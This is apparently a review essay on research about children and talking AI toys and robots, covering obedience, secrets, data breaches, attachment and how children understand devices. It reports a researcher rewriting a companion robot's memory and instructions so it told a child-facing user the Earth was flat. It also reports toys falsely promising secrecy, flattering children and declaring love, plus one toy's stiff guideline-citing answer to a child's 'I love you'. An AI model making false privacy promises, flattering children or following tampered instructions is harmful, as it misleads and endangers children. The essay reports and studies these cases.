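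Adult authority may matter even more. The experimenter in Plymouth called the robots by name, made eye contact with them and treated them much like the other participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have deferred to authority the experimenter had given the robots. Cayla, by contrast, urged children to ignore an adult's instruction. Perhaps children tend to follow a device that adults seem to support and resist one that contradicts adults. Researchers could test this by having an adult introduce the same robot to some children as a trusted helper and to others as a machine that often gets things wrong. At home, a toy usually has an adult's support from the start because a parent bought it.

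### Telling a secret

The repeated prompts at the box came from an earlier experiment on secrets. As Williams and colleagues describe it, Cindy Bethel and two colleagues (2011) compared how much prompting children aged 4 to 6 needed before they told a secret to a robot or an adult. The children played follow-the-leader with both. The lead investigator had told each child a secret and asked the child to keep it. During a break in the game, the robot or the adult prompted the child up to five times to reveal it.

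The children seemed as likely to tell the secret to the robot as to the adult, after a similar amount of prompting. This is based on the researchers' qualitative observations, because the statistical results were inconclusive. The secret belonged to the investigator, so a child who told it was breaking a promise under pressure. In that respect, the experiment is closer to the test with the box than to a child telling a teddy bear about being afraid of school.

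*Robot-Mediated Interviews* cites a study by Fior and others in which 85.9 percent of children thought a robot could be their friend, but only 45.7 percent said they would share a secret with it. Many of the children evidently thought they could be friends with a robot without telling it secrets.

McReynolds and colleagues asked nine children about secrets after they had played with Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino. For ethical reasons, they did not ask the children to tell the toys anything private. These were the answers:

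| Child | Does the toy remember what you say? | Would you tell it a secret? | Could your parent hear what you said to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 6 | Yes | No | Depends |
| Boy, 10 | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Boy, 6 | No | No | No |
| Boy, 8 | No answer recorded | No | No |
| Boy, 6 | Some of it | Maybe | Probably |
| Boy, 7 | Yes, but it deletes it | No | No |
| Girl, 9 | Maybe | Maybe | Probably not |
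| Girl, 7 | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Boy, 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

The children's answers are more varied than a University of Washington press release, *Kids, parents alike worried about privacy with internet-connected toys* (2017), suggests. It stated that children did not know the toys were recording them. Four of the nine children said that the toy remembered what they told it, although one of them thought it deleted this later. Remembering is not quite the same as recording, since a friend remembers a conversation without keeping a copy that other people can play. Only the six-year-old girl in the first row explicitly said that her parent could hear her words if the toy was recording.

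Both children who would tell the toy a secret believed that it remembered things. The six-year-old boy in the last row appears to be the one whose answers McReynolds and colleagues considered inconsistent. He also thought that his parent could not hear what he said. When the parent explained that everything he shared with the doll would end up on the computer, he replied, "That's pretty scary." This suggests that his answers were consistent, because he knew that the doll had a memory but not that anyone else had access to it.

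Hello Barbie was designed to let parents listen to the recordings on a website and share them on social media. None of the nine parents wanted to share them. One mother thought the recordings might help if her daughter was going through something difficult and had come to see the doll as an ally, though she would rather hear about it from her daughter directly. Others worried about what the company would do with the recordings. All of them had nevertheless clicked the large orange button that gave the company permission to record.

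### What children say and what they give away

Children who say they would not tell a toy their secrets may still answer when it asks for their phone number. In the University of Twente master's thesis *Agents presenting themselves as Strangers during Privacy Permission Requests*, Zwart (2021) observed children aged 8 to 12 as each talked for five minutes with "Rob", which was either a Google Home Mini speaker or a Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face. Rob explained why it wanted four pieces of information and asked permission to collect each one. A firm no scored 1, a hesitant no 2, a hesitant yes 3 and a firm yes 4.

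In an earlier pilot survey, Zwart asked other children about sharing the same information. The right-hand column combines the averages for the 60 children whose conversations Zwart analysed, out of 79 who took part.

| Information | Survey | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 2.27 | 3.83 |
| Phone number | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Brand of computer at home | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Access to contacts | 1.12 | 1.90 |

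The children in the conversation were more willing than those in the survey to share each of the four, but nearly half of the total difference came from the name. Giving a name when asked is ordinary good manners, and Rob had a plausible reason to ask, which was to address the child personally. Most children still did not give their phone number. Some said no only because they didn't know a number by heart, so the score overstates their caution. Because the survey and the conversation involved different children, the table cannot show whether any particular child said one thing and did another.

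The children's answers to a question after the conversation show such a gap more clearly. Almost all of them had agreed to give their name, but 27 percent said they had given out no personal information. Perhaps they did not count a name as personal. Another 35 percent thought they had told only Rob, and 38 percent thought the company behind Rob had received the information, either alone or along with Rob. A few children told Rob more than it asked for, including that they were being bullied at school or felt insecure about a medical diagnosis.

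Zwart also tried to make the company more noticeable. For some children, Rob's voice changed when it asked for information, and on the Furhat robot its face changed too. This was meant to remind children of warnings about strangers. One child found the new face so frightening that she left the room to fetch the researcher. But neither the change nor the type of device, robot or speaker, made a significant difference to how much children shared. Only six children heard the speaker change its voice and recognised it as a stranger, so the study was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect.

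Children shared about the same amount however well they remembered what Rob had said it would do with their information (a correlation of -0.04). Zwart concludes that many other things may influence what a child tells a device, such as what the child already knows about privacy. The children's comments varied widely. One nine-year-old thought robots could always be trusted because they keep information in a secret file, while another saw no reason to tell a robot something she would not tell a stranger.

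Children may also misjudge how much they have told a device. *Getting acquainted* found that children's sense of how much they had disclosed to a robot correlated with how intimate their disclosures were, but not with the actual amount. Children may therefore remember having said something personal better than they remember how much they said. Questionnaires that ask how much they tell a toy may measure how close the conversation felt.

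Their reactions can also be hard to read. In *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, Leite and Lehman (2016) studied how children responded when a robot revealed private information about them. Zwart reports that the children said they liked the robot very much, but their parents saw negative emotions in their faces when it revealed the information. The children may have been polite, or they may have disliked the disclosure but still liked the robot.

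Designers can also encourage children to say more. *Better Data from AI Users* describes a field experiment with robots in children's homes. The robot's talk about itself and its remarks involving the child each strengthened the other's effect on what the child disclosed. People often open up to someone who has just done the same, and a toymaker can script a toy or instruct its language model to make use of this. As the paper's title indicates, the child's answers are also data for the company.

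### Who else was listening

In 2026, several makers of AI toys turned out to have left children's conversations open to outsiders. The problem is older than generative AI. McReynolds and colleagues mention a breach at VTech, a maker of children's tablets, in which hackers accessed the data of over 200,000 children, including pictures and chat logs. Toys that hold open-ended conversations give companies more data to store.

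In January, security researchers found that Bondu, which makes AI soft toys, had left more than 50,000 chat logs on a web portal open to anyone with a Gmail account, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* adds that the portal also showed names, birth dates and family details. Bondu closed the portal quickly and said it had found no evidence of misuse.

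In February, two US senators wrote to the toy company Miko about a public database that appeared to contain all of its toy's spoken replies. The senators' staff could download the toy's side of thousands of conversations, according to 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026). The replies often included the child's name and details of the conversation, so they could reveal what the child had said.

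The largest of these cases involved Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which security researcher Sammy Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations. Adults use the robot too, but more than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. Short audio recordings and photographs of children were also available at public web addresses.

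These cases prove that companies kept the conversations, but they are weaker evidence of how freely children confide in toys. Parents may have entered some of the names and birth dates when setting up the toy, and 50,000 chat logs could be mostly requests for stories. Researchers could learn more about what children confide from the logs than from any survey, but they could hardly read them without repeating the breach of privacy.

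Azdoufal could also change what a robot said. With the permission of a reporter who had bought an Eiliko, he altered its memory and instructions, and it began to insist that the Earth was flat. When the reporter mentioned a teacher, the robot said the teacher was wrong. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car. The children who scolded Cayla might well have argued with this robot too, but they had known the doll for only a few minutes. A child who has talked to a robot every day for months may find it harder to dismiss what it says.

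Before the robot's behaviour changed, the reporter had asked it whether it shared what it heard. It answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had a complete transcript of the conversation within minutes. It is sensible to ask a friend for such a promise before confiding in them, because they can decide to keep it. Eiliko's language model could produce the promise but had no control over who could open the company's database.

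## Friendship, affection and attachment

Children use the word "friend" broadly. In a study by Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch, 65 percent of children aged 6 to 10 said a voice assistant they knew could be a friend, according to Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*. But 83 percent said it was okay to sell it, which suggests that many did not think of it as they would a human friend. Some children may call a device a friend because it is pleasant to talk to, and others because they believe it cares about them, which is the belief that mainly worries adults.

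### What a hug shows

A child who likes a toy enjoys it and wants to play with it again. Friendship is mutual, since friends choose each other, care how the other feels and sometimes fall out. A parasocial relationship is a bond with a character or device that cannot return it. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how audiences felt about performers they had never met.

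Developmental psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than most people do. An attached child seeks out a particular person, usually a parent, for safety and comfort. She runs to her father when a dog frightens her, protests when he leaves, and explores more boldly when he is nearby. A comfort object, such as a blanket or an old teddy bear, also soothes a child, especially at bedtime or when a parent is away. The child may insist on one particular blanket without thinking it cares about her.

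A child's hug can reflect affection, pretend play, a need for comfort or attachment. A child who hugs a new toy during cheerful play probably likes it, and may also be pretending to be its mother. If she reaches for the toy whenever she is upset, it has probably become a comfort object. Before calling the bond an attachment, researchers would want to see that she seeks out this toy over others when frightened and misses it when it is gone. They would need weeks or months to establish this.

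Ratings of closeness can mislead in the same way. *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) studied 86 children aged 3 to 8 who talked with a storytelling robot. The children felt about as close to it as to a pet, a favourite toy or a parent, though less close than to a best friend. But they had only just met the robot, and a frightened four-year-old is unlikely to have gone to it rather than to her mother.

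Researchers also disagree about the word "parasocial". Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that people misapply it to voice assistants, AI companions and social robots, often meaning only that the relationship is unreal. A television character never responds to the viewer who imagines a relationship with them, whereas a talking toy responds to what the child has just said. Banks is right that the conversation goes both ways, but the affection may still be only the child's, which is what worries most people who use the word about toys.

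### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published a year-long study of generative AI toys and children up to the age of five. It was the first systematic study of its kind, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The researchers surveyed early years practitioners (39, according to AcademicJobs), then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

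The researchers also filmed 14 children aged 3 to 5 playing with Gabbo, Curio's soft robot, for 6 to 15 minutes at London children's centres. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They kept the study small so they could observe the play in detail, and focused on families from disadvantaged areas.

Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. When a five-year-old told the toy "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked how she would like to proceed. In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, Gibson says that toys need safeguards but that this one may have overcompensated. Gibson thinks a toy should not say that it loves a child, but could call the remark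 sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like hers, and offer a hug. Gibson would want to try this answer with families first.

A three-year-old boy asked Gabbo several times whether it was sad, and it eventually said it was feeling great, according to an opinion piece against AI toys in Common Dreams. When he then said "I'm sad", it replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", and asked what they should talk about next. Dezeen explains that Gabbo had misheard him as saying "you're sad", which makes its reply reasonable. The opinion piece presents the exchange as a toy shutting down a child who wanted to talk about his feelings, though he may have been trying out an idea rather than feeling sad. Goodacre and Gibson still have reason to worry about how the reply sounded to him, since he had said he was sad and the toy had cheerfully changed the subject.

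Gabbo was also poor at pretending. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. When another child told it to go to sleep, it explained that it did not sleep, as Goodacre told Spichak in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*. Both answers contradicted the child, which a teddy bear that can't speak never does. The problem is harder to fix because both answers were true, and adults want a toy to be honest about being a machine, while a child who hands over an imaginary present wants to hear that it is lovely.

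*A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the same play sessions, reports that the children often wanted other people to join in. Gabbo made this difficult by sometimes mistaking a parent's voice for the child's. The children's wish for company is slight evidence against the fear that such a toy will draw them away from people, at least during a first meeting with a parent nearby.

Goodacre cautioned that the hugs and declarations of love might simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations. She also saw the potential for an unhealthy relationship with a toy that, in one practitioner's words, "they think loves them back, but doesn't". The study could not show how many children believed the toy loved them, and it had no ordinary soft toy for comparison. In earlier research, children said much the same about a stuffed dog as about the robot dog AIBO, so some of the 14 children would probably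 have hugged and kissed a plush robot that did not talk.

Many of the practitioners accepted that AI toys might help children with language and communication, but they thought social roles such as friendship were inappropriate for a toy, according to *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*. The report recommends that regulators limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children, as The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* explains. This precaution is based on professional judgement, since the 14 play sessions could not show whether such talk does lasting harm.

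### What parents report about voice assistants

Parents see much more of a child's relationship with a device than a researcher can in 15 minutes. *Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents* (Hoffman, Owen and Calvert, 2021) draws on an online survey of 92 parents, 70 of whom had a voice assistant. It analyses the emotional bonds of 58 children aged 3 to 10, whose average age was about five and a half.

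The parents' answers fell into three groups, much as they do when researchers ask about children's favourite television characters. The first was attachment, which here means that the character makes the child feel safe and comforted. The second was personification, or treating the assistant as having human qualities. The third was social realism, the child's sense that the character is real. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that children develop close emotional ties with these devices and treat them as humanlike beings with feelings.

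The survey cannot show that children become attached because they see the device as a person. Personification is one of the three parts of the bond it measures, so a child who thinks Alexa has feelings automatically gets a higher relationship score. To test the connection, researchers would have to compare the attachment answers with the personification answers instead of using the total score. Parents also had to guess what their children felt, and a parent who jokes about Alexa as a member of the family might give high ratings on both sets of questions.

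Hoffman and colleagues also report that the link between talking to the assistant and having an emotional bond with it ran in both directions. Children plausibly talk more to a device they are fond of and grow fonder of one they talk to. But the parents answered a single survey, which is much better evidence that talking and fondness go together than of which came first.

Even a strong bond of this kind may not last. The same research group at Georgetown University found that young children form close relationships with media characters and later "break up" with former favourites, according to the university's *Recently Completed Surveys*.

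### When the novelty wears off

Several researchers have followed children and robots for longer. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, describe 17 children aged 4 to 6 who met a furry dragon robot called Green eight times over about two months. Green and each child took turns telling stories on a tablet. A hidden operator chose Green's lines from a script.

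In interviews, 87.5 percent of the children said the robot Green was their friend. Their interest during the games matched their interview answers, but the researchers acknowledge that children tend to say what adults want to hear, so they also looked for rapport in the children's language. People who get on well tend to use small words such as "the", "and" and "but" in similar ways, so software scored how similar each child's use of these words was to the robot's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

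The children's scores in the first four meetings correlated at 0.80 with their scores in the last four, and the averages hardly changed. On this measure, children who had good rapport with Green early on kept it, but rapport did not grow as the robot became familiar. However, the measure comes mainly from research on adults, and some children said very little in their stories. The scores may also partly reflect how a child tells a story, whoever is listening.

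Other robots became less exciting with time. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, describe a nine-week primary school trial in which children played with a humanoid robot less and less, and a nursery where some toddlers eventually ignored the robot Qrio. They also cite Kühne and colleagues, who found that 8- and 9-year-olds usually saw a robot as most humanlike when they first met it, although some continued to see it that way.

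Zhao and McEwen studied what happened to a robot after children outgrew it. Twenty families in the Toronto area with a child aged 3 to 6 took part in a 2021 study of Luka, a small robot with expressive eyes that reads picture books aloud. Four years later, the researchers interviewed 19 of them again. The children no longer needed help with picture books, and most families used Luka much less than in the first year, but 18 of the 19 still had it.

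Eight children said that the robot Luka was like a friend or part of the family. Lucas, aged nine, compared it to a little brother and said, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone." Ten children speculated that Luka had feelings or got lonely, usually with an embarrassed laugh, as if they knew they were pretending. Ella, aged eight and afraid of the dark, took Luka to her room to play stories or soft music because it felt as if somebody was there. She was using the robot as a comfort object, and its ability to talk perhaps helped.

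The families' decision to keep Luka is weaker evidence of the children's affection than it may seem. The families had bought the robot, and people keep many things they have paid for. Parents often wanted it as a souvenir of their child's early years, and one explained that throwing it out would feel wrong, like discarding a gift. Some parents were attached to it themselves, and one father admitted that he was the one who had said they should not give it away.

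### Belief, closeness and the toy's own words

The results for Luka suggest that a child can be fond of a robot without seriously believing that it has feelings. But believing it might still bring a child closer to the robot. Fondness could also lead to the belief, since people who grow fond of an old car sometimes start to talk about its moods. Or the toy's own words could produce both. If a toy tells a child "I love you", the words imply both that it has feelings and that she is special to it.

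A toy can also give contradictory messages about its feelings. In 2022, the researcher Veronica Barassi tried Miko 3, a talking robot for children, at home. When she asked whether it had feelings, it answered, "No, I don't have feelings, last time I checked I am a Robot." In other conversations, it said that it loved her, that they were best friends, and that it dreamt and cared about things. Barassi calls this "emotional ambivalence" in *I am a Robot but I care*.

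Barassi worries less that children will believe the robot loves them than that such toys teach them to see robots as a kind of being. Miko 3 said it was different from objects like toasters and got its energy from electricity as humans get theirs from food. These examples come from an adult's conversations with the robot, so they don't show how a child would have understood it. A six-year-old might believe the denial, the declaration of love, or neither. She might also decide that robots have their own way of loving people.

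Researchers could test the three explanations by changing one thing at a time and measuring both how close children feel to a toy and whether they think it has feelings. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What the researchers change | Belief leads to closeness | Closeness leads to belief | The toy's words lead to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult explains that the toy has no feelings | Children feel less close | Closeness stays the same | Closeness stays the same |
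| Children spend more time with a toy that never mentions love or friendship | Belief stays the same | Children who feel closer believe more in its feelings | Belief stays the same |
| The toy stops saying that it loves the child | Closeness falls only if belief falls | Belief falls only if closeness falls | Both fall |

The experiment with Nao by van Straten, Peter and colleagues was much like the first one, and the explanation did not make children feel less close to the robot. This is the best evidence that children's closeness to a robot does not come from believing it has a mind. The children were 8 and 9, though, and a younger child might react differently to hearing that a beloved toy has no feelings.

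*The Effects of Social Presence and Familiarity on Children–Robot Interactions* reports on 14 children, with an average age of almost 11, who spent time with a companion robot on four days. Children who saw the robot as more like a person also reported better rapport with it. After several meetings, rapport with the robot had grown among all the children, but their sense of it as a person had not changed. If closeness made a robot seem more like a person, that sense should have grown too. But with so few children, the researchers could easily have missed a small change.

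The third experiment would be the most useful for judging toys on sale, but so far the evidence is indirect. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier research, found that children felt closer to robots that responded to them or interacted emotionally. In Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's study of 86 children, the robot told some children about its poor hearing and adapted its speech to match how some of them talked. These techniques made the children happier during the session and more accepting of the robot. But telling a child about poor hearing is much milder than calling the child a best friend.

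Researchers may hesitate to give young children a toy that says it loves them to see whether they believe it. They could instead recruit families who already own such a toy and switch off its talk of love and friendship for half of them. Every month, they could ask the children about the toy's feelings and ask parents who or what the child turns to when upset. If children who believed in the toy's feelings later grew closer to it, but early closeness did not predict later belief, the belief probably came first. A third group with a silent soft toy would show how much of the affection depends on conversation.

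### The cases for harm and for benefit

Goodacre worries mainly that toys declare their friendship to children who are only starting to learn what friendship is. A child may then tell the toy about her feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either. In the Cambridge sessions, the toy sometimes failed to comfort children, but the study did not examine whether they confided less in their parents at home.

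Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who studies early development, worries that AI companions will replace the conversations with adults through which young children learn. Babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen. NPR describes one explanation, which is that social interaction opens a "social gate" in the brain. Suskind thinks a conversational AI may open this gate too, which could make it both a powerful teacher and a risky companion. The research on babies supports her claim that human conversation matters, but it cannot show how much of that conversation an AI toy would replace, since a child might talk to the toy when she would otherwise have watched television.

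The opinion piece in Common Dreams adds that AI toys avoid conflict, while children learn to share and negotiate by quarrelling with each other. It also argues that more empathetic toys would be worse because they would compete more successfully with people. If so, fixing Gabbo's clumsy replies would reduce children's frustration but increase the danger. Designers who improve the toy's conversation should also check how much time children spend with other people.

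There is little direct evidence for either side. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* screened 346 search results and found only seven relevant studies of toys for children aged five and under. These studies contained little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health. According to Spichak, all seven came out between 2019 and 2022, before toys with large language models became common. An estimated 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, so even a rare harm could affect many children.

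The best evidence of benefit concerns learning. Children who told stories with the robot Green knew an average of 13.4 of 24 target words before the study and 18.9 afterwards. Those who heard stories suited to their language ability gained 6.9 words. The others gained 2.5, but only four of them had scores. The study had no group without a robot, so some of the learning may have come from the tests or from preschool. Children with better rapport with the robot did not score significantly higher on vocabulary, but they borrowed more of its phrases, and children who borrowed more tended to know more words at the end.

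In research on a talking version of the cartoon character Dora, children aged 4 to 6 who knew Dora better answered her maths questions faster. But children answered just as quickly when a responsive voice asked the questions and no character appeared, according to Digital Wellness Lab. A toy may therefore help a child practise maths by listening and responding well, without claiming to be the child's friend.

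Robots may also comfort children. Ella used Luka in the dark, and Zhao and McEwen cite research in which PARO, a therapeutic robot that looks like a baby seal and does not talk, reduced stress and pain in children and adults. Suskind also told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a robot, though they still have to learn to read in front of people.

### When the robot stops working

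How a child reacts to losing a toy can reveal more about their attachment than whether they hug it during play. When one family's Luka robot ran out of battery, nine-year-old Ethan cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He was relieved when it started up again, and his mother has kept it charged ever since. Another child became tearful in an interview while remembering how much they used to love the robot.

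Companies can also end a robot's service for every family at once. After Sony stopped supporting its AIBO robot dogs, some owners in Japan held funerals for them, as Zhao and McEwen recount. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working because it depended on online services. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news. Those families were probably not typical, since few parents film a child who isn't upset.

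Distress at separation can be a sign of attachment, but children also cry over losing things they are not attached to, such as a balloon. Better evidence would be whether the child still asks for the robot weeks later, particularly when frightened or ill, and whether she accepts another toy instead. If the robot runs on a company's servers, researchers could also test what the child is attached to, because the robot's character can be changed or moved to another body. They could ask whether she would rather have her old robot with a new personality or a new robot that remembers her. Choosing the old robot would suggest a bond like the one children have with a blanket, while choosing the new one would suggest attachment to a character that the company could change with a software update.

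## Understanding how the device works

A child understands a device if they have a working model of it, meaning a rough idea of where its answers come from, what it stores, who made it and why it fails. The model doesn't have to be complete. A child who knows only that a speaker sends each question to a company's computers can work out that it will stop answering when the Wi-Fi is down and that someone at the company might see the questions.

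Knowing the word "programmed" does little to help children understand how a device works. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) recorded two girls of about ten discussing Alexa's programming at a Scottish primary school. One wondered whether programmers had put the answer to every possible question into Alexa. The other said no, because the programmers would have needed to know the future to answer questions about the weather. Both girls knew the word, but it didn't help them work out where the weather forecast came from. Many of the children Flanagan and colleagues interviewed thought a device could disobey its programming.

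### The speaker at home

Andries and Robertson surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two schools in 2022 and interviewed 28 children aged 6 to 11 in small groups. Of the children in the survey, 92 percent had a smart speaker at home, usually Alexa. These were some of their answers:

| | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa is smart | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| It always gives correct information | 35% | 44% | 21% |
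| It can make decisions | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| It can think for itself | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| It has feelings | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| It chooses to do things | 13% | 32% | 55% |

When asked what kind of thing Alexa was, 82 percent of the children picked "artificial intelligence" and 1 percent picked "human". Yet about two-thirds of the children thought that it had feelings or might have them.

Andries and Robertson conclude that most of the children overestimated the speaker's abilities. The 35 percent who thought it was always correct clearly did, but the 79 percent who called it smart may not have, since many adults would say the same. The oldest children were the most likely to call Alexa smart, although they knew it made mistakes.

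In the interviews, one of the oldest boys gave a fairly accurate explanation. He said that microphones pick up the name "Alexa", that the device compares the speech with a huge collection of recorded voices, and that it then looks up what "kitchen lights" means in a database. Other children thought that people sat at computers listening and typing in answers, or that one man had recorded "every possible thing in the world". The child who described the typists was wrong about how the device works, but sensibly concluded from this explanation that Alexa could not think for itself.

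For *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, Lovato, Piper and Wartella put a Google speaker in the homes of 18 families with a child aged 5 or 6 for about two weeks. These younger children gave similar explanations. One boy thought the speaker "looks things up on her phone". A girl also thought it used a phone and said you just can't see the hands. They were wrong about the phone but right that the speaker gets its answers from somewhere else. Eleven of the 18 children said it was alive, mostly because it could talk or sounded like a person.

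The speaker gave these children few clues about why it failed. It transcribed 89 percent of their questions correctly but fully answered only half. After it told one girl that squirrels don't particularly like pumpkins, she asked why they eat them, and it replied that it didn't know how to help with that. She could not tell from this reply whether the speaker had misheard her, had no answer, or had lost track of what it had just said.

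Children know least about what happens to their words after they speak to the device. In the Scottish survey, 82 percent said they did not tell the speaker secrets, and 71 percent would be upset if strangers could hear what they said to it. The children in the interviews imagined burglars and hackers, and one boy thought that a secret might travel from one Alexa to another until the whole world knew it. But they did not realise that other people in the house may be able to look through their requests, or that the company's staff may have access to them. Other companies make add-on programs for Alexa, called "skills", and none of the children seemed to know that these companies might receive their data.

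These findings about storage come mainly from the 28 children in the interviews. The survey questions covered how children would feel if someone could listen, but not what they thought the speaker stored. However, one child wrote that it listens and "tells the company that it works for". Both schools were also in fairly well-off areas, where children may be more used to such devices.

Some of the older children tried to explain Alexa using a school lesson in which they had written exact instructions for making a jam sandwich. The lesson teaches what a program is, but a smart speaker recognises unfamiliar voices using statistical patterns learned from many examples. Andries and Robertson therefore recommend that schools teach the basics of machine learning as well.

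### Eight children and three Curio toys

When a generative toy fails, often in the middle of a game, the child also has to work out why. Dangol and colleagues observed this at the University of Washington in two sessions in October 2025. The eight children, aged 6 to 11, belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology. Three used AI every day, one did not use it, and one was not sure. The children played in groups of two or three, with one Curio toy per group, and the researchers studied 262 minutes of video and the toys' conversation logs.

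The children began by collecting facts. After they had asked about names, birthdays and favourite numbers, a boy called Logan (all the names are pseudonyms) announced that they knew three things about their toy. Ivy said they knew four, because the toy didn't know Taylor Swift. The children also tested the toys' bodies. Elias tickled his toy's toes and was sorry that it did not laugh. Ivy was surprised when the toy Grem said it couldn't swim. In the same reply, Grem called her Nina, the name of another girl in her group, which suggested that it could not tell the two girls apart.

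Then the toys stopped doing what the children asked. Elias tried several ways of telling his toy to go to bed, but never used the exact phrase it needed, and complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, the toy sometimes told them to use the Curio app, which Joon and Malik called "advertising". When Nina asked Grem for a story, it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do.

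The children did not give up at once. They repeated themselves, spoke louder, held the toy closer, shook it and banged it on the head. Joon first asked politely for a different song, then said "stop" several times, and finally tried "go to sleep". Elias and his partner Owen told their toy it was under arrest. When it went on talking, they followed one of its suggestions and asked for a joke, and they and the toy briefly played together.

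The children also tested the toy. Joon and Logan moved from multiplication to long chains of division, until Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy was unsure what he meant. He thought he had found its limit, although uncertainty was a reasonable response to a number that doesn't exist. Teasing exposed a more serious weakness. Elias told the toy that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and the toy cheerfully suggested having fun in pre-K. When the boys asked whether it had chocolate on its face, it answered, "my favorite candy is you."

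Some of the play became hostile. Children called the toys ugly and dumb and joked about sending them to the dump. Logan accused one toy of being evil, and when it denied this, he asked whether an evil person would say that. The toy replied, "You got me there." Joon repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy misheard as something about rocks.

Dangol and colleagues argue that the toys' constant friendliness encouraged this, because the children learned that meanness had no consequences. They suggest that designers consider toys that set boundaries or signal discomfort. But no group had a toy that objected, so the study can't show whether objections would have calmed the children or amused them. Frustration with the toys may have mattered as much. When Joon drew Grok in water as a punishment, he explained that the toy didn't work or listen.

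For the last activity, the researchers wrote seven scenarios in which an AI toy causes trouble and used the language model GPT-5 to turn them into unfinished comics. Each child completed at least three. The toy copies the child's phrases, retells a story differently, reveals a secret to the family, responds badly to a child who is upset, breaks and comes back with the same voice in another plush body, repeats a friend's mean remark, or demands payment to remember the child's friends. In the comic about the secret, Elias threw the toy in the trash, while Ivy wanted an apology and decided not to tell it any more secrets. In the comic about payment, Sofia bargained with the toy as if it set the price, asking whether she really needed to pay $4.99 a month for extra memory. Joon complained about the product instead, writing that Grok was "overpriced".

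The children learned from the breakdowns that the toys were unreliable and had some specific limits, but they learned little about the causes. A silent toy might be switched off, might not have heard, or might still be preparing its reply, so Nina had to shake Grem and ask whether it was awake. The description "doesn't listen" fits a stubborn person better than a program that needs one exact phrase. Joon and Malik learned more by comparing the toy with Alexa, which they said interrupted less and responded faster. Joon thought an Alexa with a stuffed body would be fine. He had worked out that the problem was how the toy handled conversation, not that it was a soft toy.

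These eight children had more practice than most at criticising technology in front of adults, and the sessions covered only first encounters with one company's toys. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Aayushi Dangol warns parents that such toys may give wrong answers, flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment. The toys flattered the children often, but the sessions were too short to show whether the children would become attached.

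### Children as designers and testers

In the ToyTalk study by Xiao and colleagues, 76 children aged 7 to 9 created their own toy characters, whereas the children in Washington used characters that Curio had created. Teachers ran the two-week workshop at five elementary schools in the southeastern United States. Each child uploaded a photograph of a familiar toy to a website, described its character by answering simple questions, and then talked or typed to it. The teachers also explained that a language model works by predicting likely next words.

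Nearly half of the toys were stuffed animals, and the rest included cars, dolls, a guitar and a tennis ball. Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyse, 41 percent gave the toy a job helping or caring for people, such as cleaning or doing homework. About two-thirds described it as kind, happy or otherwise warm, and 58 percent made rules against rudeness, such as not saying bad words. Few described it as intelligent or knowledgeable. That may reflect what children want from a toy, but the lists of suggested words on their worksheets could have steered them.

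Once the toys could talk, the children questioned them closely. The researchers classed 1,541 of the 2,539 messages from 68 children as tests:

| What the child tested | Share of tests | Children (of 68) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and character | 33.2% | 61 | "What is your special job?" |
| Knowledge | 32.2% | 60 | "What is 16 × 17?" |
| Abilities and limits | 21.5% | 60 | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
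| Memory | 9.1% | 36 | "What's my name?" |
| Relationship with the child | 4.0% | 24 | "Do you like me?" |

This is a broad definition of a test, since a child who asks a toy about its favourite food may just be chatting. Other messages were plainly experiments. One child told the toy that its name was Mia and asked for its name the next day. Another asked a toy Lamborghini what would happen if a wreck fell on it, then changed one detail and asked what would happen if the wreck fell on the windshield. Nineteen children told their toy something false to see whether it would agree. One claimed that the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate two pears on Wednesday, and the toy corrected this to Tuesday. After a new rule to correct mistakes was added to the toy's settings, the child made the same claim again.

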